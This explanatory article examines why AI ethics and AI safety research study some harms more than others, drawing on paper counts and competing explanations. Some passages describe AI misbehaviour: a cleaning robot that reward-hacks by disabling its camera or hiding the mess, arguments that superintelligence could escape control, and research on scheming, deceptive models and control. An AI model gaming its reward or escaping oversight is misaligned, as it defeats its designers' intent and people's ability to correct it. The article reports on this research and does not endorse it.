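# Why AI Ethics and AI Safety Research Studies Some Harms More Than Others

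## The two fields and four explanations for what they study

AI ethics and AI safety are fields of research on the harm artificial intelligence can do. AI ethics covers harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions nobody has to answer for. AI safety covers ways of keeping capable AI systems from causing harm through misalignment (the system pursues a goal its developers did not intend), misuse (someone uses the system to do damage) or loss of control (people can no longer correct or stop it). These definitions follow *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva's paper with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute. Researchers in both fields write far more about some harms than about others, and they disagree about why.

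Amazon's hiring tool is a good example of an ethics problem. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon Scraps Secret AI Recruiting Tool that Showed Bias Against Women*, reported for Reuters that a team at Amazon began building software in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The software looked for patterns in ten years of CVs, most of which came from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's club. Amazon edited the software to treat such words as neutral, but it had dropped the project by early 2017 because it could not be sure the software would not find another way to discriminate, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*.

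Amazon's tool was an experiment, but a dispute about hiring software in wide use is now before a US court. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). The allegations remain unproven, but more than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of the case. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes filings of November 10, 2026, in which Workday opposed letting applicants sue as a group and called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

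In AI safety, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever it finds no mess. Engineers would train the robot by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and comes to favour those that score well. The robot can score well by cleaning the office, but also by switching off its camera or throwing an opaque sheet over the mess. A robot that takes either shortcut is working as programmed, but the reward its designers wrote differs from what they meant. The paper calls this reward hacking. In an office the result is a dirty floor, but a more sophisticated system can find more dangerous shortcuts, and one that runs an industrial plant may do harm before people can correct it.

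The two problems are more alike than the names of the fields suggest. Amazon's software also did well at the task its developers gave it, finding people who resembled past applicants, but badly at the one they had in mind. Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that AI safety researchers often diagnose a badly specified objective, while AI ethics researchers look to the institutions around the system and the old inequalities it repeats at scale. A safety researcher might try to repair the hiring tool's objective, whereas an ethics researcher would ask why so few of the CVs came from women and how a rejected applicant could contest her score.

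### Origins and main topics

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) dates the formal beginnings of both fields to the mid-2010s, when organisations were starting to adopt AI. In AI ethics, researchers organised a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in 2014, in response to a White House report on the dangers of big data. Their call for participation, still available as NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, included questions such as how a classifier can stay accurate without discriminating and how to define fairness formally.

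A conference now called ACM FAccT grew out of this and similar workshops. It first met in February 2018 at New York University's law school and drew on computer science, statistics, the social sciences and law. According to ACM FAccT, its funders included the MacArthur Foundation, Google and Facebook Research. The conference took its present name after the 2020 meeting. FAccT and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) are now the two main venues for AI ethics.

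AI safety began with philosophical arguments about machines that did not exist. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, argued that superintelligent AI could turn out so well or so badly that research on aligning it had to come first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, argued that a superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and lead to human extinction. Extinction is one form of existential risk, which also includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Roytburg and Miller credit the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues with turning these worries into a technical agenda.

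That paper came from researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. One of them, Chris Olah, wrote in a post for Google, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical and speculative, and that the concerns needed grounding in real machine-learning research. Besides reward hacking, the agenda covered four problems: harmful side effects, supervision that is impractical to provide often, dangerous trial and error during learning, and conditions that differ from training. Near the end, the paper listed privacy, fairness and transparency as related problems that other people were working on.

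Anyone who counts papers in the two fields meets the same few topics again and again:

- Fairness research measures whether a system treats groups of people differently, in what it allots to them, how well it works for them or how it portrays them, and looks for remedies.
- Privacy research tries to protect the personal information that a system learns from or gives away.
- Interpretability research examines a model's internal computations to explain how it gets from input to output.
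- Red-teaming means attacking a model as an ill-intentioned user would, to find out what harmful output it can produce.
- Alignment training adjusts a model's behaviour towards what its developers want, usually with example answers or with judgements about which of its outputs are better.

Fairness normally counts as ethics, while red-teaming and alignment training count as safety. The other topics fall partly under each. Silva classifies methods for learning from data without exposing it as ethics, but attacks that extract training data from a large language model as safety. Silva also classifies interpretability as safety, but explaining an automated decision to a person it affects as ethics.

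### Why "AI safety" has no agreed boundary

Rules like Silva's are necessary because nobody has settled what AI safety includes. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish three conceptions of the field in *What Is AI Safety?*. The Safety Conception includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce any kind of harm from AI systems. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field to catastrophic harm from future systems. The Engineering Conception limits it to research that applies the techniques of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

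These definitions classify research differently. Auditing a hiring tool for bias is safety research under the Safety Conception but not under the Catastrophic one. A philosophical essay on whether intelligent machines would seek power counts under both, but not under the engineering definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that many safety researchers would endorse the broad definition if asked, yet speak and act as though a narrower one were true.

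They favor the broad definition, partly because they think the same causes produce both kinds of harm. For example, a language model can write hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. They also argue that a broad field would judge each project by how much harm it prevents. Work on catastrophe would lose its automatic priority but could still earn priority on merit, though they doubt it would. A researcher who expects catastrophe would dispute that, and no definition can resolve the disagreement, because it concerns how likely and how bad the harms are. Even the broad field would leave out some of AI ethics, such as work on whether those who hold power over AI hold it legitimately, or on justice for people whom a system has already harmed, because that work has aims other than preventing harm.

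Other sources draw the boundaries of AI safety differently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to unintended harm without an attacker, which would make much red-teaming part of security. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares how two policy documents use the term. In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, safety includes protection from discrimination, while in California's bill SB 1047 it meant preventing mass casualties and huge financial losses, so a model could meet either standard and fail the other.

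The results of counting papers in each field depend partly on where the boundary between the fields is drawn. Silva deliberately adopts a narrow definition of safety because it matches the frameworks that leading AI companies use to decide which risks require action. Under this definition, research on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless a paper treats the bias mainly as a safety problem for advanced models. A count that uses it will therefore find little safety research on discrimination, partly because the definition classifies such research as ethics, as Silva acknowledges. Roytburg and Miller use a broader definition that includes robustness (whether a model copes with unfamiliar or hostile inputs), so they count many papers as safety that Silva does not.

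### Too much or too little, compared with what

A claim that researchers neglect a harm is incomplete without a baseline. Emphasis here means a topic's share of research compared with a stated standard, and each available standard has a weakness. Comparing companies with universities can show that they differ without showing which has the balance right. Comparing a field with its own past shows growth, which may be overdue or excessive.

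Recorded harm works badly as a standard for both fields, even though it looks like the most objective one. No record can include human extinction, so by this standard any research on existential risk is too much. Records also miss harms that victims never notice. For example, a job applicant may never learn that a hiring tool screened them out.

Even if harms were perfectly recorded, there would be no reason why research should be proportional to harm. A serious harm with a known remedy may need enforcement more than research, and researchers may have no workable way to study another that is just as serious.

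A topic's share of papers can fall even as the number of papers about it grows, because shares must add up to 100 percent. Suppose a conference accepts 100 papers on AI harms one year, 50 of them about fairness, and some years later accepts 400, 100 of them about fairness. The number of fairness papers has doubled, but their share has dropped from half to a quarter. A falling share is therefore not enough to show that existential risk draws attention and money away from present harms, as the distraction argument claims.

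### The explanations and what each predicts

Besides researchers' own views of which harms matter most, four things could explain what they study: funding, ties to AI companies, which problems can be solved or measured, and the habits of academic disciplines. Funding is the most obvious explanation. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe the tension between the fields as a struggle over scarce resources, including funding, and note that the two communities prioritize different problems and funding sources. (Kasirzadeh is affiliated with Google DeepMind as well as a university.) If funding drives the choice of topic, people with similar training but different funders should study different harms, and their topics should shift, after a delay, when a large funder arrives, leaves or changes its priorities.

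AI companies give researchers grants, hire them, write papers with academics, and decide who gets access to their models and usage records. If these ties shape research, researchers who have them would write less about harms from products already on sale, which can lead to lawsuits like the one against Workday, and more about problems whose solution makes a product easier to sell. The gap between researchers with and without ties would be widest in post-deployment research, which studies a model's effects once people use it, and narrower in pre-deployment research, which studies the model in the laboratory before release.

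Tractability is how likely work on a problem is to make progress with available methods. Both fields considered it from the start. Amodei and colleagues picked problems "ready for experimentation today", and the organisers of the 2014 fairness workshop presented their issues as open to "novel computational solutions". Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that technical work on existing systems is much easier to do and assess than work on systems that do not exist. AI ethics faces a similar difficulty because calls for justice or inclusivity are hard to translate into changes to a model, an objection that Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. If tractability explains which harms get studied, research on a topic should grow soon after a new dataset or test makes it measurable, regardless of who funds it. Harms that are hard to measure should remain little studied, even among researchers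 with no company ties.

Another explanation is the habits of disciplines. People learn in graduate school what makes a good question and what counts as evidence, and reviewers later hold them to those standards. Bo and colleagues cite human-computer interaction, a field that grew out of computer science and engineering and where qualitative research needed deliberate advocacy to win acceptance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference exclusively its own. Safety researchers who want peer review therefore often submit to general machine-learning conferences and have to meet the standards of reviewers there. If this explanation is right, a sociologist and an engineer with the same funder will still study different harms, and a researcher who changes employer will keep studying the same topics.

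All four explanations have to account for the evidence better than a simpler one, that researchers study what they think matters most. Someone who believes AI could end humanity has a reason to work on that risk even if it is unlikely, and someone who sees software rejecting applicants today has a reason to start there. If this explanation is right, researchers' topics should match beliefs they held before choosing them, stay the same when the funder changes, and change when new evidence about harm appears. It is hard to test because it can be true alongside any of the other four, since training, colleagues and employers all shape judgement. Most researchers would probably give it sincerely as their own reason, whatever else influenced them.

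Many patterns fit more than one of the four explanations, or fit one of them and the researchers' own judgement equally well:

| Possible pattern | What would predict it | Evidence that would help separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Grant holders write about the funder's favourite topics | Funding; own judgement | What the same people wrote before the grant, and what they write after the money stops |
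| Company researchers publish mostly on red-teaming and alignment training | Company ties; tractability, since they have the models; own judgement | Whether university researchers with equal access to models choose the same topics |
| Researchers test models automatically and seldom study people | Tractability; disciplinary norms | Whether they begin to study people once money and participants are available |
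| Companies publish little about harm to users after release | Company ties; disciplinary norms | Whether social scientists inside companies publish on it |

Company ties and tractability give opposite predictions about how much company researchers publish on post-deployment harm. Companies hold the usage records, so their researchers can study this harm more easily than anyone else. If tractability determined what gets studied, companies should publish more on it than universities do.

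### Selection and influence

Even a perfect match between funder and topic does not show whether the funding or the choice of topic came first. For example, a hypothetical doctoral student, Ana, has published two papers on bias in lending software. A foundation concerned with existential risk gives her a three-year grant, and by the end of it she has published five papers on AI models that deceive the people overseeing them.

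One account is selection, in which Ana read Bostrom in her second year and changed her mind about what mattered, and the foundation chose her because she already agreed with it. Without the grant, she would have written the same papers more slowly on other money, or left research. The other account is influence, in which Ana had no strong view, her old funding was running out, and she wrote an application to suit what was on offer. Without the grant, she would still be working on loans. Her list of publications, and the foundation's name in their acknowledgements, would be the same in both cases. It is similarly hard to tell whether a company laboratory recruits people who already share its priorities or whether people come to share them after they arrive.

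Ana's two earlier papers on lending are consistent with both selection and influence. A better test would follow applicants who narrowly missed the same grant. If they moved to deception research anyway, that would suggest selection, whereas if they continued their earlier work, that would suggest influence. This requires the names of unsuccessful applicants, which funders seldom publish. The test can also miss early influence, because a student who wants the grant may change topic a year before applying and so appear to have been committed all along.

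Selection can also change what a field studies. If the foundation funds fifty already convinced researchers who would otherwise have left research, work on deceptive models grows even though no one has changed their mind.

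## Counts of papers by topic

Counts of papers show which harms are studied more than others, but they cannot separate selection from influence as causes. The most detailed count is in a November 2026 paper by Silva and Oduro, who classified 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), and three cover natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL). The other three (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO) cover ethics and society and account for only 2.5% of the papers.

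Both authors have a stake in the dispute. Silva did most of the work during a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics, and both argue that AI safety leaves harm to Black people out of its idea of catastrophe. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who wrote that modern Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as representing all of humanity. However, they set out three expectations and named the results that would contradict each one, and all three expectations held.

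### How a language model sorted the papers

Silva and Oduro had a language model read the title and abstract of every paper, in two stages, because a keyword search would have struggled with ambiguous terms. "Alignment" can mean lining up two images as well as matching a system to human values, and "bias" is also a term in statistics. In the first stage, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash put each paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, the reliability and explanation of narrower models, or everything else. They told it to choose ethics or safety when in doubt, because the second stage could remove papers that didn't belong but could not bring back excluded ones. The first stage kept 5,202 ethics papers and 3,172 safety papers.

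In the second stage, a later version of the model reread those abstracts and scored how central the concern was to each paper. Removing papers that treated it as a minor point left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers, together 9.2% of the total. The model also recorded each paper's main topic, its methods and evidence, and whether the abstract mentioned race or harm to people.

To check the labels, the authors ran samples through a different model, Gemma 4, and calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by chance:

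kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the two models agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they agreed perfectly. Kappa was 0.89 for the first-stage decision to keep or drop a paper, and between 0.70 and 0.91 for the social harm and race labels. It was lowest, at 0.46, for the confirmation step in the second stage. The models agreed on 85% of papers in that step, but they would have agreed on roughly 72% by chance because most papers passed. Their agreement was therefore about 13 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 28.

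One author then read all 131 disagreements in the samples and agreed with the main model in 96 of them, including 29 of the 34 about confirmation. This is somewhat reassuring, but it relies on a single reader who was not independent of the study. Neither check can identify papers that both models misclassified in the same way.

### Growth since 2020

| | 2020, all ten conferences | 2025, all ten conferences | 2025, machine-learning and language conferences only |
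|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 19,701 |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 1,255 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 836 (4.2%) |

Most of the growth in safety papers is recent. The conferences accepted 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, the year safety papers overtook ethics papers.

The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled over the whole period. Their share of all papers was 4.6% in 2020 and 6.0% in 2025 by Silva and Oduro's totals, although they describe it as staying between 5% and 7%. Ethics therefore grew somewhat faster than the conferences, but its 2025 share was below its peak of about 7%. The share followed a similar path at the seven machine-learning and language conferences that Silva and Oduro call mainstream. The paper's totals imply that it averaged about 3% there in 2020–22 and about 5% in 2023–24, then fell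 to 4.2% in 2025.

The drop in ethics papers' share weakly supports the distraction argument. The number of ethics papers at mainstream conferences still rose, from a little over 600 a year in 2023–24 to 836 in 2025. The drop in share could be the start of displacement, or a temporary effect of conferences growing by 39% in a single year.

The measured growth in safety papers depends on the confirmation step, which is the least reliable part of the method. The authors report that the first-stage count runs about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the confirmed count in every year. If the papers removed at confirmation are included, safety's share of all papers rises from 2% to 2.5% in 2020 to about 8% in 2025. That increase is still fast, but it is three- or fourfold instead of thirteenfold. Safety leads ethics by only 69 papers in 2025, and a slightly stricter or looser confirmation step could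 reverse their order.

### The largest and smallest topics

Fairness accounts for 42% of the ethics papers, and privacy and surveillance for 23%. A mixed group that includes misinformation, copyright and philosophical foundations makes up 17%. Accountability, participation, law and auditing each account for between 4% and 5%.

Papers are spread less evenly across the finer categories. Silva and Oduro count 949 papers on privacy but 27 on surveillance and policing. They count 883 on whether systems distribute things like jobs and loans fairly, but 58 on the people who label data and do other work behind AI, and 18 on anti-discrimination and rights law. In the big categories, a researcher can write down a formal definition, change an algorithm and measure an improvement, as the tractability explanation predicts.

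However, the same result could come from how the conferences select papers. Almost half the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML concern privacy. Those at FAccT and AIES are spread across governance, participation and accountability, which machine-learning conferences rarely publish. We cannot tell from a count whether researchers avoid those subjects because they are hard to study, or study them and send the results elsewhere.

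Three topics make up 72% of the safety papers: interpretability (35%), red-teaming (19%) and alignment training (18%). Papers that the conferences accepted in 2024 and 2025 account for 85% of the safety papers, so these figures mostly describe those two years.

Over the full period, the share of safety papers on understanding models fell from 56% to 33%, while the share on attacking, defending or constraining them rose from 18% to 60%. Research on red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards grew as companies released chat models, which suggests that researchers turned to the problems of those systems.

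The shares for 2020 should be read with caution because they are based on only 34 papers. The study describes agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason, as having "almost disappeared". Its share fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, but the number of papers went from 6 to about 8. The share fell because research on other topics grew much faster.

The most striking figure in the breakdown is 28. That is how many safety papers, 1.3% of the total, have as their main topic one of four subjects closely tied to catastrophe:

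- scheming and deception by models (14 papers)
- evaluations of dangerous capabilities (11)
- control, meaning ways to keep a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned (2)
- biological risk (1)

Silva and Oduro conclude that the field's peer-reviewed papers almost never study the risks that the field cites in public to justify its work. If they are right, this is a problem for the field and also for critics who say that safety research is mostly about existential risk, since so little of it deals with catastrophe.

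But 28 is too low a count of papers on catastrophe. Each paper has one primary topic, so a paper that uses interpretability to detect deception can count as interpretability. Concern about catastrophe also motivates other topics on the list. Scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that outperform them, has 113 papers, and agent foundations has 37. Another 3 papers study "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Adding these to the 28 gives 181 papers, or 8.3%. How much of the interpretability work also belongs in that total depends on why researchers did it, which is often missing from the abstracts.

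### Methods, evidence and who appears in the abstracts

Silva and Oduro recorded how each paper supports its conclusions. A paper can use several kinds of method and evidence, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

| Method or evidence | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 68.5% | 93.8% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 2.2% | 37.6% |
| Attacks on a model | 3.5% | 21.4% |
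| Human studies | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| Data from participants | 9.8% | 1.1% |
| Evidence from systems in use | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| Audits of a system | 4.9% | 0.4% |

About 24 safety papers and 440 ethics papers include a human study. Like safety research, ethics research relies largely on automated measurement, and nearly nine in ten ethics papers include no human study.

Part of the gap may come from where the two fields publish. About 97% of safety papers appear at mainstream conferences, compared with 66% of ethics papers. If human studies cluster at FAccT and AIES, safety and ethics papers at NeurIPS might look much more alike. Comparing the two fields within single conferences would help separate the norms of a venue from those of a field, but the published table doesn't include that comparison.

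Silva and Oduro also found that 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Much of this difference comes from the definitions. Papers are classed as ethics because they concern harm to people, while catastrophic risk and generic "harmful content" do not count as social harm.

Among safety papers, only 2% of those on interpretability mention harm to people, compared with 17% on alignment training, 22% on red-teaming and 46% on auditing. The overall share barely changed as the field grew, from 10.6% in 2020–22 to 11.3% in 2023–25.

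Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and six of those mention it just as an attribute in a dataset. None of the safety papers names Black or African-diaspora communities, while 77 ethics papers do. The count of 77 is a minimum because the model missed indirect descriptions such as "dark-skinned patients".

Across both fields, 254 papers focus on race. The three small ethics conferences published 55% of them, and the four machine-learning conferences published 30 papers. Race is a small topic in ethics too, making up 5% to 7% of papers every year.

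### How much depends on the definitions

The narrow definition of safety affects the counts most. Silva and Oduro compared their classifications with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had sorted papers from many of the same conferences under a broader definition that also covers uncertainty and all explainability. For the 4,317 papers in both datasets, the table shows how Silva and Oduro's first stage classified the papers under each of Roytburg and Miller's labels.

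| Label under the broad definition | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | Other machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two teams largely agree on which papers are about ethics, but they disagree on nearly three-quarters of those that the broader definition counts as safety. This changes the relative size of the two fields. In Roytburg and Miller's full dataset, 45% of papers are purely safety and 46% are purely ethics, whereas Silva and Oduro confirmed nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers. Agreement is 97% at FAccT but only 37% at NeurIPS, so the definition matters most at the kind of conference where safety research has grown.

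The rule that social bias in language models usually counts as ethics affects the totals less. The category of representational harm and social bias contains 690 papers, some of which have nothing to do with language models. Moving all of them to safety would give 2,872 safety papers and 3,536 ethics papers, so ethics would still have the majority.

The rule has a bigger effect on what the study can show about race. To address this, Silva and Oduro also recorded the vocabulary that each race-focused abstract uses for the harm, regardless of the paper's class. They found ethics vocabulary in 245 of the 254 abstracts, and safety vocabulary, alone or alongside ethics vocabulary, in 3. Some papers in the corpus show that toxic-language filters, which are a safety measure, harm speakers of African American English, yet these papers describe the harm as an ethics problem. The vocabulary counts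 are better evidence of a real divide than the class totals, but they measure how researchers describe racial harm and don't explain why so few study it.

Reading only abstracts probably lowers several of the figures. A paper on alignment training, for example, may include a test for racial bias in the body but not in the abstract. The counts therefore measure the topics researchers choose to put in their abstracts, which are fewer than the topics they study.

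A larger gap is the work that never reaches these conferences. The corpus leaves out journals, workshops, preprints and company reports. It also leaves out the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where evaluations of dangerous capabilities would naturally appear. These omissions matter especially for safety. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) noted that a considerable amount of the field's research appeared only in preprints and blog posts, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation, withheld most of its work for security reasons.

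Ethics research is also published outside the ten conferences. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and privacy of artificial intelligence*, found articles in 199 of the 254 subject categories of the Web of Science, a large index of academic publications. Medicine, law and business were among the main contributors. Counting only papers from the ten conferences therefore leaves out both blog posts about catastrophe and law-review articles about liability, and nobody knows which omission is larger.

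### The Stanford AI Index

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the latest edition of a yearly survey of AI, counts papers on "responsible AI", a label that covers both ethics and safety. A keyword search of six of the same conferences (the four on machine learning, plus FAccT and AIES) found 992 papers in 2023, 1,278 in 2024 and 1,521 in 2025.

Security and safety was the largest topic in 2025, with 641 papers, followed by fairness and bias with 462, transparency and explainability with 405, and privacy and data governance with 248. A paper can count under several topics, so these counts add up to more than the total of 1,521 papers.

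Safety is also ahead in this count, but it grew much more slowly. Between 2023 and 2025, security and safety rose from 276 papers to 641 and fairness from 212 to 462, so both slightly more than doubled. By Silva and Oduro's count, safety papers increased eightfold in those two years. Different categories again explain part of the gap. The Stanford topic includes the security of all kinds of AI systems, so it started higher, and much of the interpretability research that Silva and Oduro count as safety would fall under transparency. The Stanford count also omits the language conferences.

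The two sources also disagree about the overall trend. Stanford HAI reports that responsible AI has stayed at about 8% of papers at the general conferences since 2019, although at AAAI it fell from around 13% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. In Silva and Oduro's data, ethics and safety together rose from 5.1% of all papers in 2020 to 12.4% in 2025.

The keywords probably miss many relevant papers. They matched only 67% of the papers at FAccT and 55% of those at AIES, although nearly all papers at both conferences are relevant. They may well miss a larger share at NeurIPS, where authors describe the same concerns in more technical language.

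In 2025, China contributed 812 of the responsible AI papers Stanford HAI counted, and the United States contributed 394. A year earlier, China had 322 and the United States had 788. Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publishing generally. A change this large in one year could partly reflect how the compilers assigned papers to countries. If the change is real, funding from American foundations and companies can explain only part of what these conferences publish.

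### Social topics in language research

For *NLP for Social Good*, Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort about 47,000 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research, into nine social topics. AI harms and inclusion were the fastest-growing topics between 2019 and 2025, while poverty, peacebuilding and the environment remained little studied. The "AI harms" topic combines opaque models, toxic output, privacy, red-teaming and false answers, so we can't tell from its growth whether ethics or safety research grew more. Their funders included the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the European Research Council, the German research ministry and Schmidt Sciences, the last through a grant called SAFE-AI.

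A 2024 review found only 20 papers in language research that dealt with socio-economic status in any way. One reason may be that poverty is hard to study. People seldom state their income in a post or an interview, so researchers use substitutes such as education or average earnings, and studies that use different substitutes are hard to compare. Most of the datasets are also not public. Company ties are a less likely reason for the gap, since a study of poverty seldom threatens a company's product.

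The finding on peacebuilding is less certain. *Good Intentions Beyond ACL* (2025) sorted the Anthology's social-good papers by the United Nations' 17 development goals and found that peace accounted for 25.6% of them. It suggests that the category may include research on detecting hate speech. Karamolegkou and colleagues put hate speech under "digital violence" and limited peacebuilding to human-rights monitoring, conflict prediction and physical safety. Whether peace counts as a leading or a neglected concern of language researchers therefore depends on how hate-speech papers are classified.

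*Good Intentions Beyond ACL* found that social-good papers outside the ACL Anthology give less attention to peace and inequality than those inside it.

Another survey, *LLLMs* (2025), tracked research on the limitations of language models. Social bias was the topic of 26% of the ACL papers on these limitations in the third quarter of 2022, but its share then settled below 15%. The decline is not statistically significant and starts from a brief peak, so it is weak evidence of a retreat from ethics.

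### What earlier keyword searches counted

Before language models made it easy to sort abstracts, researchers classified papers by searching for keywords. *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* (2018) searched the titles of papers in leading AI and robotics venues and found ethics-related words far less often than the names of popular techniques. It called this result "possibly troubling".

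A title is a poor guide to a paper's subject, and the choice of search words can be odd. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) searched titles for words including "privacy", "racist", "law", "security", "sentience" and "workforce", as well as "fool", "fooled" and "fooling". Its list did not include "fairness", and "bias" appeared only in the phrase "machine bias". A paper with a title about fair lending algorithms could be missed, while one about fooling an image classifier with altered pictures counted as ethics.

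Juric and colleagues, at the University of Zagreb, divided the fields almost the opposite way from Silva and Oduro. Their search terms for AI ethics included "friendly AI", "superintelligence" with "risk", and "existential risk" with "AI", and they classified fairness as a branch of technical AI safety. A reader who saw only the headings would therefore associate extinction with ethics research and discrimination with safety research.

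They adjusted each query until about 90% of the papers it returned were relevant. This limits the number of irrelevant papers but doesn't show how many relevant ones the query missed. Their strongest result was that interpretability and explainable AI drove the growth of AI safety up to 2019. For that topic, they searched for little more than "interpretable" or "explainable" alongside a general term for AI. This helps explain why decision trees and fuzzy systems, both much older than the safety field, rank among the most common techniques in their results.

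Zhang and colleagues at the University of Technology Sydney, funded by the Australian Research Council, collected 4,375 records on the ethics of AI. Their query combined "artificial intelligence" or "big data" with a list of terms that included "fairness", "moral", "liability", "addiction" and any word beginning with "crimin". Criminal investigation was one of the seven main research communities they found, and the *Russian Journal of Criminology* was one of the most productive sources. Some of those papers concern crimes committed with AI or the use of AI by police, which is a reasonable part of the subject, but criminology would not have been so prominent if the query had used "bias" and "discrimination" instead.

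The team left "privacy" out of the query because it would have brought in many technical papers on cybersecurity with no ethical content. Privacy was still a leading concern, especially for health records. This finding is more robust than the one about crime because the researchers had not searched for privacy by name, though including "big data" in the query must have raised the count.

The boundary between AI ethics and AI safety was unsettled, and to some extent still is, so none of these word lists is simply wrong. *AI Ethics* (2024), a keyword analysis of two decades of literature, lists superintelligence and human enfeeblement among the key issues of AI ethics, along with privacy and fairness.

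## Close readings of what papers say about harm

Word searches can mislead even when the list of words is sensible, because they ignore how writers use the words. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) searched the conference's papers for words from a psychologists' dictionary of moral terms. Words listed under loyalty made up 19% of the matches and those under authority 18%, which seems odd for a conference about fairness. But the most common of these words included "group", "community", "order" and "protect", which the papers probably used to discuss fairness.

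Reading papers and coding them by hand avoids this kind of mistake. Coding means giving each paper labels from a written list, such as "defines bias" or "names the group harmed". The labels can record how researchers define a harm, who they think suffers it and what they accept as evidence, which a count of topics does not. But people can read only a few hundred papers, whereas Silva and Oduro's language model sorted nearly 70,000. The labels also depend on the views of whoever wrote the list.

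### Four years of FAccT

Two of the five authors of *Four Years of FAccT* coded all 224 papers and extended abstracts from the conference's first four years, 2018 to 2021. Fairness was a topic of 69% of them, transparency and accountability of 26% each, and long-term social impact of 17%. (A paper could have several topics.)

The coding also showed what researchers meant by "fairness" and "accountability". Most fairness papers examined whether a system's results differ between social groups, and few examined whether the way it reaches decisions is fair. Papers on accountability mostly proposed auditing tools or industry standards, which companies can apply to themselves, and included little about regulation or how to enforce it.

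Researchers also often reused the same datasets. Of the 75 papers that used a ready-made dataset, 14 used Adult Income, which comes from a US census, and 13 used COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants rated by a US risk-scoring program. Another 8 used German Credit, which contains data on 1,000 loan applicants. Only 23 of the 224 papers used original data.

Laufer and colleagues also emailed a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 replied. The respondents rated the development of algorithms fairly high for intellectual merit, but below three of the other four topics for benefit to society and priority for future work. This fits the explanation based on disciplinary habits, since it suggests that people in the field value some work more for its intellectual merit than for how much it is needed.

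Some respondents worried about company influence. One wanted FAccT to be more careful about giving key positions to researchers from big technology companies. Another feared that companies would adopt parts of the research in ways that barely help the people affected and give harmful systems "a false sense of legitimacy". A third wrote that "some questions are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research". Respondents suggested remedies such as stricter disclosure of funding and fewer company researchers on the organising committee, though others hoped that FAccT would find a way for industry to contribute.

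These comments show that some insiders suspected company influence, but not how many did or whether that influence changed what anyone studied. The response rate was 6.5%, so people with a complaint may be overrepresented. Audits of authors' company ties are a more direct test of influence.

The study's five authors all worked at American universities. Some had also worked in industry, and three had long been involved in FAccT research. The authors described their politics as liberal, progressive or left-wing. Their funders included the US National Science Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation, which has also funded FAccT.

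### Who the papers say is harmed

A paper about fairness may have little to say about the people whom an unfair system hurts. Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, tested this on 526 papers from FAccT and AIES, covering the same four years. They read each paper's abstract, introduction and closing sections, and made up to three judgements:

- **Concreteness:** whether the paper deals with an existing application or real people, or treats ethics through hypothetical cases, universal principles or mathematics.
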